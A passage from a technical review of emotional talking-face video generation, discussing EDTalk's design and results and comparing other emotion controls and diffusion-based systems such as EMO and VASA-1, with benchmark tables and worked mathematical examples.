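The first term is high when $z$ lies near the middle of the bell curve. The second accounts for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around $w$. Tan and colleagues print only the first term, presumably as shorthand, since using it alone would reward a flow for squeezing every pose towards zero. They also penalise errors in the reconstructed pose weights and in the change from one frame to the next, which discourages jerky movement.

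A flow avoids the frozen stare that comes from averaging different head turns. When some speakers turn left on a phrase and others turn right, the flow can map one half of the bell curve to left turns and the other half to right turns. A random draw then nearly always gives a turn that somebody might make.

Expression weights can come from a reference clip, or from the voice and transcript together. A version of HuBERT adapted to this task processes the audio, a language model trained to recognise emotion in dialogue processes the text, and a small network turns their outputs into 10 weights. The training targets are the weights that the already trained expression module extracts from real emotional footage.

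A synthetic voice may sound flat, and a transcript may contain no emotional words, so the network must work even when one source is uninformative. During training, Tan and colleagues sometimes hide the sound or the transcript at random. If the random draws in their formula are evenly distributed, the network gets both sources half the time and each one alone a quarter of the time.

The illustration uses two sentences read by a text-to-speech program. The face looks happy for "I will be very happy if my paper is accepted!" and sad for a sentence containing the word "sad". This is an easy test because both transcripts name the emotion. It doesn't show that the system would detect anger in a sentence that doesn't name it, such as "The meeting has moved to Thursday".

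### Results on emotional footage

For the main test, Tan and colleagues took a neutral frame of a MEAD speaker, added the soundtrack of one of that speaker's emotional clips, and tried to reproduce the clip. They used the clip itself as the expression reference, so EDTalk's emotion accuracy of 67.32% measures how well it copies an expression it has been shown, and is little evidence of how well it can infer one from a voice.

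The table compares EDTalk with some of the systems described earlier and with three other emotional ones. PD-FGC also separates facial movements in stages, StyleTalk copies a speaking style from a reference clip, and EAT takes an emotion label. Mouth distance is the average distance between mouth landmarks in the generated and real videos.

| System | FID (lower is better) | Mouth distance (lower is better) | SyncNet confidence | Emotion accuracy |
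|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Lip | 44.51 | 1.438 | 8.774 | 13.69% |
| SadTalker | 39.31 | 2.038 | 7.065 | 14.25% |
| EAMM | 31.27 | 2.543 | 1.762 | 31.08% |
| PD-FGC | 30.24 | 1.571 | 6.239 | 44.86% |
| StyleTalk | 24.77 | 1.800 | 3.553 | 63.49% |
| EAT | 21.47 | 1.750 | 7.984 | 64.40% |
| EDTalk, lips from audio | 17.70 | 1.537 | 8.115 | 67.32% |
| EDTalk, lips from video | 15.55 | 1.102 | 6.889 | 68.85% |
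| Real video | 0 | 0 | 7.364 | 79.65% |

EDTalk combines accurate lip movement, clear emotion and a clean picture better than any other system in the table, but its lead over EAT in emotion is only about three percentage points, on four test speakers. EDTalk has a better mouth distance than Wav2Lip on HDTF but a worse one on MEAD when both generate lip movement from audio, although Tan and colleagues say that Wav2Lip's is worse.

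EDTalk's lead shrinks on footage from outside its training datasets. On 200 clips from VoxCeleb2, its SyncNet confidence was 6.591, lower than EAT's 6.864 and PD-FGC's 6.686. PD-FGC also had a smaller mouth distance than EDTalk, 1.743 compared with 1.851, but PD-FGC was trained on VoxCeleb2.

### Removing one part at a time

A more informative set of tests removed parts of EDTalk and repeated the MEAD measurements.

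| Version | Emotion accuracy | SyncNet confidence | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 67.32% | 8.115 | 17.70 |
| No orthogonality | 38.71% | 4.398 | 17.82 |
| No banks | 9.68% | 2.316 | 26.84 |
| Lips and pose only | 16.75% | 8.474 | 19.57 |
| Lips only | 15.13% | 8.291 | 31.92 |

Without orthogonality, emotion accuracy and SyncNet confidence both fell by more than 40%, while FID barely changed. The generator still drew clean faces, but they made the wrong movements, as you would expect if mouth and expression interfere with each other. Without the banks, emotion accuracy was worse than guessing, and image quality also fell.

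Tan and colleagues accept the full system's lower SyncNet confidence as a trade-off for emotion, but part of the drop may not reflect worse mouth movement. An angry or happy mouth differs from a neutral one saying the same word, and adding expression to lips and pose brought the generated mouth closer to the real one, improving the mouth distance from 1.645 to 1.537.

Emotion accuracy was highest with 10 expression vectors, at 67.32%. It was 53.26% with 5, 61.34% with 20 and 59.65% with 40. For the mouth, 20 vectors worked best. Tan and colleagues don't explain why adding more vectors made results worse, but a bank with more than it needs may pick up movements that belong in another bank. The paper gives a single figure for each version and no margin of error, so differences of a few points may not mean much, but the drop without banks or orthogonality is too large to dismiss for that reason.

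### What the training costs

The whole training procedure runs on two NVIDIA RTX 3090s, consumer graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. Separating mouth from pose takes about an hour, the expression stage about six hours, the audio-to-lips network roughly seven hours, and the pose flow one hour.

Tan and colleagues report that EDTalk took seven hours to train for separation, compared with 48 hours for DPE, an earlier system that separates only pose and expression, and 432 hours for PD-FGC. Both earlier systems also used larger machines, with eight data-centre GPUs for DPE and four for PD-FGC. EDTalk needed 54.8 hours of footage for its expression stage, compared with 2,400 hours for PD-FGC.

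The seven hours don't include the initial training of the encoder and generator, for which the paper gives no time. The later stages train quickly because those large networks are frozen. A laboratory that already has a suitable encoder and generator can add separate controls in a day, but training those networks first would take longer.

### Is the separation complete?

EDTalk's claim of separation is weakest for the pose bank. The first stage transfers only the mouth from one picture to another, so the "pose" module handles everything else, including the brows and eyes. Tan and colleagues concede that "non-mouth" would be a more accurate name. They call it pose because the HDTF faces are neutral, so head movement is the main thing that varies outside the mouth. They also show that, given an emotional video, the pose module copies the head movement but not the emotion.

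The measurements mostly support them. Emotion accuracy with lips and pose alone was close to guessing, so little recognisable emotion gets through. The bank's small size probably helps too, since it has six vectors and a rigid head can move in only six ways (three rotations and three shifts). But the separation depends on calm training footage. If a developer trained the same stage on MEAD, the mouth swap wouldn't stop the pose module from learning frowns. Even HDTF doesn't isolate head pose perfectly, because people with neutral faces still blink and look around.

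Orthogonality can't guarantee the result, because it applies to the code and not to the picture. For small movements, the generator acts roughly like a matrix $J$ that turns a change in the code into a change in the pixels. The overlap between the visible effects of two vectors is

$$(J b_i) \cdot (J b_j) = b_i^{\mathsf T} J^{\mathsf T} J \, b_j,$$

which need not be zero even when $b_i \cdot b_j = 0$. Take a generator with only two pixels and

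$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The orthogonal vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ change the pixels by $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, so both alter the first pixel. In a real generator, $J$ also varies with the face, pose and expression, so a vector that only raises the brows on a frontal face may have a different effect on a turned one. Some overlap is desirable, since a smile has to move the lips.

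Identity also leaks, although the banks are supposed to contain only movement. Tan, Gong and colleagues (2025) tested EDTalk in *FixTalk* with a portrait of one person and a driving picture of another. The result copied the movement, but the shape of the face also drifted towards that of the driving person. They attribute this to the motion codes, which still contain identity because no constraint removes it. The picture also had obvious flaws in extreme head poses. FixTalk adds such a constraint and a memory for missing facial detail. On HDTF, identity similarity rose modestly from 0.594 to 0.613, and the average rating for preserved identity from 20 viewers rose from 4.13 to 4.47 out of 5.

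In the same experiments, leakage helped when the portrait and the driving picture showed the same person, because the leaked information filled in details that the portrait lacked. In EDTalk's original MEAD test, the portrait and the expression reference always came from the same speaker, so leaked identity could not have lowered the system's scores and may have raised them.

*PerformRecast* (Liang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared EDTalk with newer systems that copy movement from video. On 50 real clips, EDTalk's average error in gaze direction was 16.3 degrees, level with the worst of 18 systems. The error was 6.6 degrees for LivePortrait, a widely used animation system from 2024, and 5.0 for PerformRecast. EDTalk also made larger errors in expression and head pose than either. These figures come from a competitor and are based on 512 by 512 pixel images, twice the width and height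 that EDTalk produces. But lower resolution alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap in gaze. EDTalk has no separate control for the eyes, and averaging expression over several frames would tend to blur quick glances.

*Learning Spatial-Temporal Coherent Correlations for Speech-Preserving Facial Expression Manipulation* (2026) lists EDTalk among the systems that separate movements implicitly, and argues that such systems often let expression interfere with lip synchronisation when the face changes shape a lot. EDTalk's drop in SyncNet confidence is consistent with this, but small.

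### EDTalk++ and the eyes

In August 2025, Tan and colleagues published EDTalk++, which adds a fourth bank of 10 vectors for the eyes and keeps the other banks the same size. It generates images at 512 by 512 pixels. EDTalk's resolution was 256 by 256, which blurred the teeth.

The training order changes as well. The first stage swaps the whole face between two frames, including the eyes and expression, so the pose module is left with little besides the head's position. This removes much of the "non-mouth" problem. The next stage swaps only the eyes, to separate them from the mouth. Eye movements occupy few pixels, so errors there count double. The expression module again comes last and supplies what is missing. But because the second stage swaps only the eyes, the mouth module has to cover the rest of the face. Tan and colleagues again rely on mostly neutral footage to keep expression out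 of the mouth module.

A diffusion model replaces the normalising flow and generates head pose and gaze together from the sound. Tan and colleagues say it makes the movements more varied and is fast enough for real-time use.

On MEAD, FID improved from 17.70 to 15.68 and mouth distance from 1.537 to 1.213. Emotion accuracy rose only slightly, from 67.32% to 68.21%, and SyncNet confidence fell from 8.115 to 8.036. It is hard to tell what produced the gains, because EDTalk++ also trained on VFHQ, a collection of more than 16,000 high-quality interview clips, and the paper doesn't test the model without the eye bank or measure gaze accuracy.

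Some of the system's other evidence predates it. The viewers' ratings and the comparison with video-driven systems exactly match the figures published for EDTalk in 2024. The test of bank sizes also repeats EDTalk's results for every size except the ones finally chosen, which makes the chosen sizes look better than a like-for-like comparison would.

Tan and colleagues describe the new separation as complete, as they did the old one. They list two remaining limits: emotion still does not affect head movement, and faces in profile can come out distorted because the generator shifts parts of a flat picture without modeling depth. They plan to add 3D information to address the distortion.

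## In what other ways can the emotion be set?

An EDTalk user sets the emotion with a picture or clip of someone else's face, or lets the system infer it from the voice and transcript. Other systems take a one-word label, a written description, or values for how strongly individual facial muscles contract. Each kind of input leaves part of the expression for the network to fill in, and some add things the user didn't ask for, such as the shape of another person's mouth.

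### A label

The 2020 system from the MEAD paper already accepted an emotion label. Gan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Emotional Adaptation for Audio-Driven Talking-Head Generation*, found a cheap way to add one to a system that had learned only to speak. Their system, EAT, learns speech from VoxCeleb2 first and treats emotion as a small correction. It describes frame $i$ by a set of 3D keypoints, which the network chooses for itself:

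$$K_i = R_i K_c + T_i + E_i.$$

Here $K_c$ is the person's face at rest, $R_i$ turns the head, $T_i$ shifts it, and $E_i$ is the deformation generated from the speech. A second network converts the label into a further deformation $\Delta E_i$, which EAT adds to $E_i$. EAT also feeds the label into every layer of the speech network as an extra input, although Gan and colleagues noticed that this can harm synchronisation.

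On MEAD, these additions raised emotion accuracy from 25% to 75%. Viewers who judged clips from other datasets recognised the emotion in half of EAT's clips and 66% of the real ones. EAT's accuracy on MEAD is 64% in the EDTalk paper and 60% or 68% in later papers, so the 75% is hard to compare with results elsewhere.

A label tends to produce an averaged expression for the same reason that ambiguous speech produces a motionless head. If some angry speakers in the footage press their lips together in a pause and others bare their teeth, a network given only the label "angry" draws a half-open mouth that none of them made. Adding an intensity level doesn't solve this. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-guided Emotion Modulation for Controllable and Photorealistic Emotional Talking Face Generation*, argue that a numbered level still contains no detail about the shape of the face. *Expressively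 Controllable Talking Face Generation via Identity-Aware AU Conditioning and Neutral-Reference Debiasing* also objects that using one label for a whole video keeps the face rigid throughout.

Labels also exclude anything that isn't on the list. *Cross-Modal Emotion Transfer for Emotion Editing in Talking Face Video* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sarcastic line from a dialogue dataset whose annotators had marked it "neutral".

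### Intensity, mixtures and lip movement in PC-Talk

*PC-Talk* can also start from a label, but it gives the user much finer control over the result. It uses the keypoints of LivePortrait, some of which correspond to particular landmarks on the lips or brows. The system adds two deformations to them, $D_l$ for speech and $D_e$ for emotion. To get $D_e$, a network $P$ predicts the movement for the same audio $a$ twice, and PC-Talk subtracts one prediction from the other:

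$$D_e = P(\text{angry}, a) - P(\text{neutral}, a).$$

Both predictions contain the movements needed for the words, so subtracting one from the other should cancel these out. For example, two numbers can describe how far one corner of the mouth moves outwards and upwards during the "ee" of "meeting". If the neutral prediction is $(4, 0)$ and the angry one is $(3, -2)$, then $D_e = (-1, -2)$. The $-2$ moves the corner down, and the $-1$ reduces its outward movement, because an angry speaker spreads the mouth less on the vowel.

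PC-Talk changes the intensity by multiplying the emotional deformation. At 1.5 times the normal strength, the corner of the mouth moves by $(4, 0) + (-1.5, -3) = (2.5, -3)$. At three times, it moves by $(1, -6)$, and the lips hardly spread for the vowel. Strong settings can damage speech, probably because stronger anger cancels more of the movement the vowel needs. PC-Talk runs its lip-correction network again after adding emotion, because the emotional deformation can harm synchronisation.

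Since keypoints belong to regions of the face, a user can give each region its own emotion. The illustrations include a sad mouth with surprised eyes and a face that smiles and cries at once. Pictures are the only evidence for these mixtures, and it isn't obvious what score would measure them. For intensity, however, *EMOdiffhead* (2024), which also offers continuous control, proposed measuring how linearly the expression changes as the user raises the setting.

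PC-Talk treats the lips similarly. It multiplies $D_l$ by a factor based on the loudness of the recording, so that a shout opens the mouth further than a murmur. It can also adjust the lip movement for one kind of sound, such as the vowel in "bee". The system stores a direction of movement for that vowel, finds how much of $D_l$ lies along that direction, and scales only that part. If $D_l = (3, 4)$, the "bee" direction is $(1, 0)$ and the factor is 1.5, the result is $(4.5, 4)$. The change also affects "tee", which has the same vowel, but barely affects "bus".

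Speaking style originally came from a fixed list of people in the training data, and attempts to extract it from a new video had worked poorly. The version of *PC-Talk* published at the CVPR conference in 2026 also accepts a reference video.

In its own tests on MEAD, PC-Talk reached an emotion accuracy of 72.3%, against 68.2% for EAT and 57.5% for EDTalk. Its SyncNet confidence was 7.83, almost the same as EDTalk's 7.75. It generates 30 frames a second, enough for live use.

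### Another face

An expression reference gives the network far more information than a word does. In *EAMM* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), the mouth follows the audio while the rest of the face follows a second video, frame by frame. Gan and colleagues point out that the user must find a video with adequate resolution, an unobstructed face and a suitable length for the audio. Choi and colleagues add that EDTalk needs a clean frontal view.

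The result can also pick up facial features from the person in the reference. StyleTalk (2023) describes the reference with the expression coefficients of a 3D face model. Wang, Weng and colleagues (2024) explain in *EmotiveTalk* that these coefficients encode facial structure as well as expression. Software estimates them from pictures, and a picture doesn't show which features are permanent. If a man's lip corners naturally sit 2 millimetres low, the software may attribute 1 millimetre to his identity and 1 to his expression. The woman in the portrait then appears to frown slightly, even though the man wasn't frowning.

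PD-FGC (2023) learns an expression code instead of using 3D coefficients. Its contrastive training pulls matching examples together and pushes others apart, which leaves only minor identity leakage. But EmotiveTalk reports that when the methods copied a happy expression from another person's video, PD-FGC deformed the lips and StyleTalk lost lip synchronisation.

Their measurements on MEAD show a similar trade-off. E-FID measures the distance between the expression statistics of generated and real video, so lower is better. StyleTalk scored 0.56 and PD-FGC 1.92, so StyleTalk came much closer to the real expressions. But StyleTalk's SyncNet confidence was only 3.86, compared with 5.15 for PD-FGC and 7.30 for real video.

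The reference video's mouth movements, which fit different words, can also carry over into the generated video. EAMM hides the reference's mouth, but this loses some of the emotion. An earlier system, GC-AVT, replaces the mouth with the one from a neighbouring frame.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Talking Head Models With Adjacent Frame Prior*, use one network to copy the whole expression, including the mouth, and a second to repair the lip movements. The second network, of the kind that animates a face from speech, redraws the lips using the edited picture and the original audio. Its training requires recordings of the same person saying the same sentence neutrally and emotionally, so the researchers align each pair in time and use the matching emotional frame as the target. The second network generates only five frames per edited picture, because longer sequences reduced both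 realism and expression.

### The voice alone

When a user supplies only a recording, the speaker's voice determines the emotion. The system must then separate the emotion from the words, which are carried by the same sound. In *Audio-Driven Emotional Video Portraits*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2021) did this by swapping, much as EDTalk later separated mouth from pose. Their system, EVP, has one encoder for content and another for emotion. It combines the content of a calm "The meeting has moved to Thursday" with the emotion of a different sentence spoken angrily, and tries to reconstruct the first sentence spoken angrily. MEAD contains such recordings, but angry and calm actors speak at different speeds, so an alignment algorithm stretches and compresses one recording to match the other.

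EVP uses emotion labels during training to help organise its emotion codes. After training, it derives the codes from audio, and a user can move gradually between two of them, for example from sad to happy. *Emotionally Enhanced Talking Face Generation* (2023) points out that any content left in the emotion code limits how independently a user can control the face.

EmotiveTalk also splits speech into a lip signal and an expression signal, but uses real faces to guide the split. The lip signal must match codes that a separate network extracts from the speaker's filmed lips, and the expression signal must match codes from the filmed expression. A penalty discourages the two signals from sharing information. The same sentence can be said with many expressions, so a diffusion model generates the expression signal with some randomness. Without the split, SyncNet confidence on HDTF fell from 8.24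 to 7.72 and E-FID rose from 0.54 to 0.66.

Wang and colleagues also let the user set the emotion with a picture, clip or text. When they supplied the expression from the real matching video, E-FID on HDTF improved from 0.54 to 0.34. This is the best case for a reference, because the real video shows the very expression the model is trying to produce. The improvement gives a rough idea of how much of an expression the voice does not determine.

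### GemTalk: adding strength to an emotion

Hu and colleagues wanted to control intensity without a label or a second video. Their system, GemTalk, extracts from the voice a latent emotion code, like the one EmotiveTalk uses, and a set of blendshape coefficients. Each coefficient measures the extent of one basic facial movement, such as opening the jaw or raising a brow. The standard set has 52 coefficients, and GemTalk drops seven that hardly ever change. It also uses the portrait to predict the coefficients, because people show the same emotion with different amounts of movement.

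In the researchers' account, the direction of the emotion code says which emotion it is, while its length should say how strong. The generator compares codes by dot products, so a longer code has more influence on the picture. But training ties the length to nothing physical, and it varies for no useful reason. GemTalk therefore sets the length of the code $f$ to 1 and uses the coefficients to choose a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$:

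$$\hat{F} = (1 + \gamma) \odot \frac{f}{\lVert f \rVert} + \beta,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. For $f = (3, 4)$ the shortened code is $(0.6, 0.8)$. If a deep frown gives $\gamma = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 0$, the result is $(1.2, 1.6)$, the same direction at twice the length. With $\gamma = (1, 0)$ it would be $(1.2, 0.8)$, which points elsewhere and might represent another emotion. A training penalty equal to one minus the cosine similarity of the old and new codes discourages such turns. It is 0 in the first case and about 0.06 in the second.

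The geometric part improved emotion accuracy only when combined with this penalty. Accuracy on a mixture of MEAD and another acted dataset, RAVDESS, was 53.6% before Hu and colleagues added the geometric part, 32.9% with the geometric part but no penalty, and 59.3% with both. EDTalk reached 55.9% in the same test and EAT 52.3%. Fifty participants rated GemTalk's emotional expression 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for EDTalk.

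In GemTalk, the user makes the face angrier by multiplying the ten coefficients most closely associated with anger. Multiplying keeps the muscles in proportion. GemTalk caps each coefficient slightly beyond the most extreme value in its data. The paper's pictures show a grin widening smoothly into a laugh.

### Muscle by muscle

Action units offer similar control through an older system for describing expressions. The Facial Action Coding System, which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, assigns numbers to visible muscle movements. For instance, unit 1 raises the inner brow and unit 12 pulls the lip corners up. An animator can read a list of units, see why a face looks sad, and change one entry, which nobody can do with EDTalk's 512-number code.

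*AUHead* (Lyu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) obtains the units from speech with Qwen-Audio-Chat, a language model that accepts sound. The model writes the strengths of 24 units as text. Listing all of them for every frame of a five-second video at 25 frames a second would take 3,000 numbers, each several tokens long. To shorten the output, the model lists only the active units, on average about seven at a time, as pairs of a position and a strength, and writes only five lists per second of video. The same clip then takes about 175 pairs.

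The model outputs the name of an emotion, then the action units. Lyu and colleagues used the F1 score to test whether this order matters. The score combines the share of active units the model finds with the share of its predicted units that are correct.

| What the model receives and writes | F1 for action units | Emotion named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Audio in, units out | 0.62 | not asked |
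| Audio in, units then emotion | 0.65 | 51.8% |
| Audio in, emotion then units | 0.69 | 67.0% |
| Audio and true emotion in, units out | 0.71 | given |

Having the model predict the emotion first brings most of the benefit of giving it the emotion. The average error in strength was 0.21, which the researchers call comparable to the disagreement between human annotators. But the model predicts the wrong emotion in a third of cases, and the units it then produces will presumably match that wrong emotion.

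In the second stage, AUHead fills in the missing frames by interpolation and converts the units into a simple drawing of the face, made of landmarks or a 3D mesh. A small added network feeds this drawing to an existing diffusion generator, whose weights stay fixed. At each step the generator makes one prediction with the units and one without, and AUHead amplifies the difference. Amplifying it more made the emotion clearer but eventually made the pictures worse, and a factor of 3.5 gave the best balance.

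Using the action units with a generator called MEMO reduced mouth distance on MEAD from 2.07 to 1.86, but SyncNet confidence fell from 6.99 to 6.63. Lyu and colleagues suspect that small timing mismatches between the predicted units and the speech caused the drop. With the Hallo generator, SyncNet confidence rose. Twenty-five viewers preferred AUHead's emotional expression in 65% of comparisons with Hallo2. Neither AUHead version builds on Hallo2, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the action units.

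Action units don't describe a face completely, although Lyu and colleagues call them complete. A list of muscle strengths doesn't include the position of the head or the colour of the skin. At five lists a second, a quick blink can fall between two of them. Speech and emotion can also use the same unit, since the lip corners move for "ee" as well as for a smile. This is probably why ICface, an early system with this kind of control, often disrupted the mouth when it changed an expression, a problem Lu and colleagues report. The same strengths look different on different people, so *Expressively Controllable Talking Face Generation via Identity-Aware AU Conditioning and Neutral-Reference Debiasing* adapts the units to each face.

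### A sentence

A written description could in principle specify an emotion as precisely as a stage direction. *EmoCAST* (Jiang, Cun and colleagues, 2025) feeds the description and the portrait to a diffusion generator through separate channels, so that the text doesn't overwrite the person's identity. Merging the two channels reduced emotion accuracy on MEAD from 83.6% to 44.9%. The text also influences how the system processes the audio.

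The choice of training pictures mattered even more. When the portrait came from the same emotional clip as the target, the network could copy the portrait's expression without using the text, and accuracy fell to 21.1%. Jiang and colleagues therefore pair a neutral portrait with an emotional target.

Their test compares three kinds of control, on MEAD and on a set of seven other portraits.

| System | Control | Emotion accuracy, MEAD | Other portraits |
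|---|---|---|---|
| EDTalk | expression reference | 29.7% | 33.6% |
| PD-FGC | expression reference | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| EAT | label | 59.8% | 32.5% |
| EmoCAST | description | 83.6% | 56.4% |

This doesn't prove that sentences work better than labels. EmoCAST also has a newer type of generator and 158 hours of training video with over 15,000 people. Its descriptions were written from emotion labels, so they may add little to them. For web video, those labels came from an automatic classifier, and Jiang and colleagues scored the results with a classifier of the same design. EmoCAST may therefore partly have learned which faces classifiers of that design label as angry.

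In *EAD-Net*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe the real videos directly, which can capture details that no label contains. They warn that richer descriptions easily weaken lip synchronisation, so they add a SyncNet-based loss.

The five kinds of control compare roughly as follows.

| The user supplies | Precision | Effort | What leaks or goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | one of about eight emotions, sometimes with intensity | one word | averaged, unchanging expression |
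| Expression reference | high, frame by frame with a clip | finding a suitable picture or clip | the other person's face shape and mouth |
| Voice | limited to what the voice conveys | none beyond the recording | spoken content mixed into the emotion |
| Action units | high, muscle by muscle | low if predicted, high by hand | mouth shape; differences between people |
| Description | depends on the training descriptions | one sentence | weaker lip synchronisation |

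### When the face contradicts the voice

A user may want an angry face with a calm recording, and systems handle this conflict differently. In EAT and PC-Talk, the label controls the expression and the audio determines the words. PC-Talk's subtraction should also remove some of the voice's own emotion, because that emotion appears in both predictions. EmotiveTalk copies the expression directly if the user supplies a clip, but if the user supplies a single picture, it generates the expression from both the picture and the speech, so a calm voice can make the face less angry than the one in the picture.

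AUHead and GemTalk take the emotion from the voice. A user could edit AUHead's action units by hand, or build on the version that receives the emotion as an input. GemTalk's coefficients change the strength of an emotion but are not meant to change its kind. Hu and colleagues trained GemTalk to handle conflicts between the voice and the portrait by pairing sad recordings with happy pictures and happy recordings with sad ones. Without this training, a happy voice and a sad portrait produced a face with a smile and sad eyes.

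Few tests cover conflicts between the instruction and the voice, but PC-Talk includes an indirect one. Its researchers applied emotion labels to HDTF, where the speakers are neutral and presumably sound neutral. PC-Talk's emotion accuracy was 72% on MEAD but 46% on HDTF, while EAT's fell from 68% to 32% and EDTalk's from 57% to 45%. Unfamiliar faces could explain part of the drop, since all three systems learned emotion from MEAD. But MEAD's actors sound as angry as they look, so the systems also had few examples of angry faces during calm speech to learn from. Li and colleagues further limited the chance to learn from such mismatches by discarding training clips in which the description and the audio disagreed.

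Sometimes the contradiction is intended, as in sarcasm. Choi and colleagues let the user set the emotion with a second recording, which can be synthetic speech in a sarcastic tone. Their system subtracts a code for neutral speech from a code for the sarcastic speech and translates the difference into a change in EDTalk's expression code. It learned this translation from ordinary emotions, without any sarcastic faces in its training data. In their example, the mouth widens more at the corners than in the EAT and EDTalk versions.

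## What did diffusion and large video models change?

EmotiveTalk, MoDiT and EDTalk++ use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture or a movement over many small steps. The approach spread quickly through talking-face research in 2024. It made head movements and expressions livelier, and it let developers start from large video models that could already generate hands, clothes and backgrounds. But some early systems needed minutes to produce a few seconds of video, so much of the later work focused on making generation fast enough for live conversation.

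### From noise to a performance

Training starts with real examples, such as the head movements in a filmed interview. The computer adds noise to an example, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that nothing recognisable remains. If $z$ is the example and $\epsilon$ the noise, the mixture at step $t$ is

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, z + \sqrt{1 - \alpha_t}\, \epsilon,$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ rises. A network receives the mixture, the step number and the matching speech, and learns to estimate the noise. To generate something new, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time. Different starting noise gives a different performance of the same sentence.

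Flow matching is a close relative that usually needs fewer steps. It draws a straight line from a random point $x_0$ to a real example $x_1$, so that the position at time $t$ is $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$. The network $v$ learns the direction of travel by minimising

$$\lVert v(x_t, t) - (x_1 - x_0) \rVert^2.$$

Flow matching doesn't need the reversible layers of EDTalk's normalising flow, so developers can use almost any network.

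Taking several steps solves the problem of the frozen stare. In the earlier example, equal numbers of speakers turned 10 degrees to the left and to the right. Let one unit stand for 10 degrees, so the real turns are $+1$ and $-1$, and let the noise come from a bell curve with a spread of 1. A perfectly trained network at position $x$ and time $t$ would then expect the movement to end, on average, at

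$$\hat{x}_1 = \tanh\!\left(\frac{t\,x}{(1-t)^2}\right),$$

and would move towards that point at speed $(\hat{x}_1 - x)/(1-t)$. If the random draw is $x = 0.5$, the expected end point at $t = 0$ is 0, because pure noise contains no information about the turn. A system that covers the whole distance in one step therefore lands on 0, the frozen stare. With two steps it first moves to 0.25, where the expected end point has risen to 0.46, and it finishes there, with a turn of 4.6 degrees that nobody made. With four steps it passes through 0.38, 0.31 and 0.42 and finishes at 1.00, a full 10-degree turn. A draw of $-0.5$ would have finished at $-1.00$.

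### Generating the picture itself

Developers can apply diffusion to the picture or only to the motion. *EMO* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the picture. It builds on Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works on compressed pictures. Stable Diffusion compresses a 512 by 512 pixel image into a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each, or 16,384 numbers per frame.

EMO generates 12 frames at a time. A second copy of the network processes the portrait and passes its features to the first to keep the face recognisable. Other layers bring in the speech, including a little of the sound before and after each frame, since people open their mouths and inhale before they speak. The system also receives the last four frames of the previous batch, a rough area in which the face may move, and an approximate speed for the head. Tian and colleagues kept these controls loose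 because they thought 3D models and landmarks made earlier faces stiff.

On HDTF, EMO's expressions were much closer to those in real video than SadTalker's were, with an E-FID of 0.116 against 0.503. EMO had a lower SyncNet confidence than Wav2Lip, 3.89 against 5.79, but 20 viewers gave it the highest ratings for both lip synchronisation (4.17 out of 5) and vividness (4.38).

EMO's loose controls have drawbacks. Strongly emotional speech sometimes makes it draw stray hands or other body parts, because emotional speakers in its training footage gesture more and only 3% of the frames show hands. It can also produce subtitle-like marks, which it learned from captioned videos. Users cannot directly choose the emotion. Each batch of 12 frames takes 15 to 18 seconds on an A100, a data-centre GPU, so the five-second clip of the woman announcing the meeting would take three to four minutes.

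*Hallo* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) also generates the picture directly, but it links the speech separately to lips, expression and head pose, so a user can adjust how much expression and head movement vary. *Hallo2* (2024) extended the system to 4K resolution and clips lasting tens of minutes, and added text labels for expressions.

### VASA-1: generating only the motion

Two months after EMO, *VASA-1* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) showed that diffusion could run in real time if it generated only the motion. The Microsoft system first encodes the portrait as a 3D block of appearance features, an identity code, a head pose and a code for facial movement.

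To separate head pose from facial movement, the researchers take two frames of the same person, A and B. They give B the head pose from A, and give A the facial movement from B. Both results should show A's pose with B's expression, so training penalises any difference between them. Without this penalty, the system had trouble copying sideways glances and crooked mouths, which in real footage tend to occur with a turned or tilted head.

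VASA-1 uses one code for lips, expression, gaze and blinking, whereas EDTalk gives the mouth and expression separate codes. A diffusion transformer with eight layers and 29 million parameters generates a sequence of these codes, together with head poses, from the speech. It takes 50 steps, estimating the clean motion instead of the noise at each step, and uses the end of each stretch of motion as a starting point for the next. A decoder then draws the frames.

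Generating everything together should help the parts of the face match, but it limits control over emotion. A VASA-1 user can set a gaze direction, a distance from the camera and an "emotion offset". The offset strengthens or moderately changes the emotion taken from the voice, but Xu and colleagues didn't design it to contradict the voice. VASA-1 is therefore a poor choice for a user who wants an angry face with a calm recording.

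VASA-1 produces 512 by 512 pixel video at 45 frames a second when it processes a finished recording. In live use it produces up to 40 frames a second, after a delay of 170 milliseconds. Both speeds are for a desktop computer with one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

On 32 one-minute clips, VASA-1's heads moved more than SadTalker's but less than real heads. They scored 0.316 on a measure of frame-to-frame movement, compared with 0.252 for SadTalker and 0.405 for real video. VASA-1's SyncNet confidence was 7.96, higher than the 7.19 of real video. Most of that lead came from guidance, which amplifies the effect of the speech in VASA-1, as it does the effect of action units in AUHead. Without speech guidance, confidence was 7.13. Stronger guidance raised it to 8.30, but also exaggerated the mouth on strong vocal sounds and made the head jitter during fast speech.

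Cutting the steps from 50 to 10 also raised the lip score, to 8.29, but reduced head movement to 0.243. This fits the toy example, since too few steps leave movements closer to the average. Training on a tenth of the footage reduced head movement to 0.229 and left the lip score almost unchanged. Extra footage seems to have given VASA-1 more varied movement without improving its lip accuracy.

The system covers only the head and upper torso and doesn't model the independent movement of hair or clothing. Xu and colleagues also wanted a wider range of emotions and speaking styles.

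### FLOAT and Ditto

*FLOAT* (Ki, Min and Chae, 2024) also generates motion, but with flow matching instead of diffusion. Its motion codes, which resemble EDTalk's, have 512 numbers and come from an encoder based on *Latent Image Animator*, with 20 orthogonal directions of movement. Unlike EDTalk, FLOAT has a single set of directions and doesn't assign them to mouth, pose or expression in advance.

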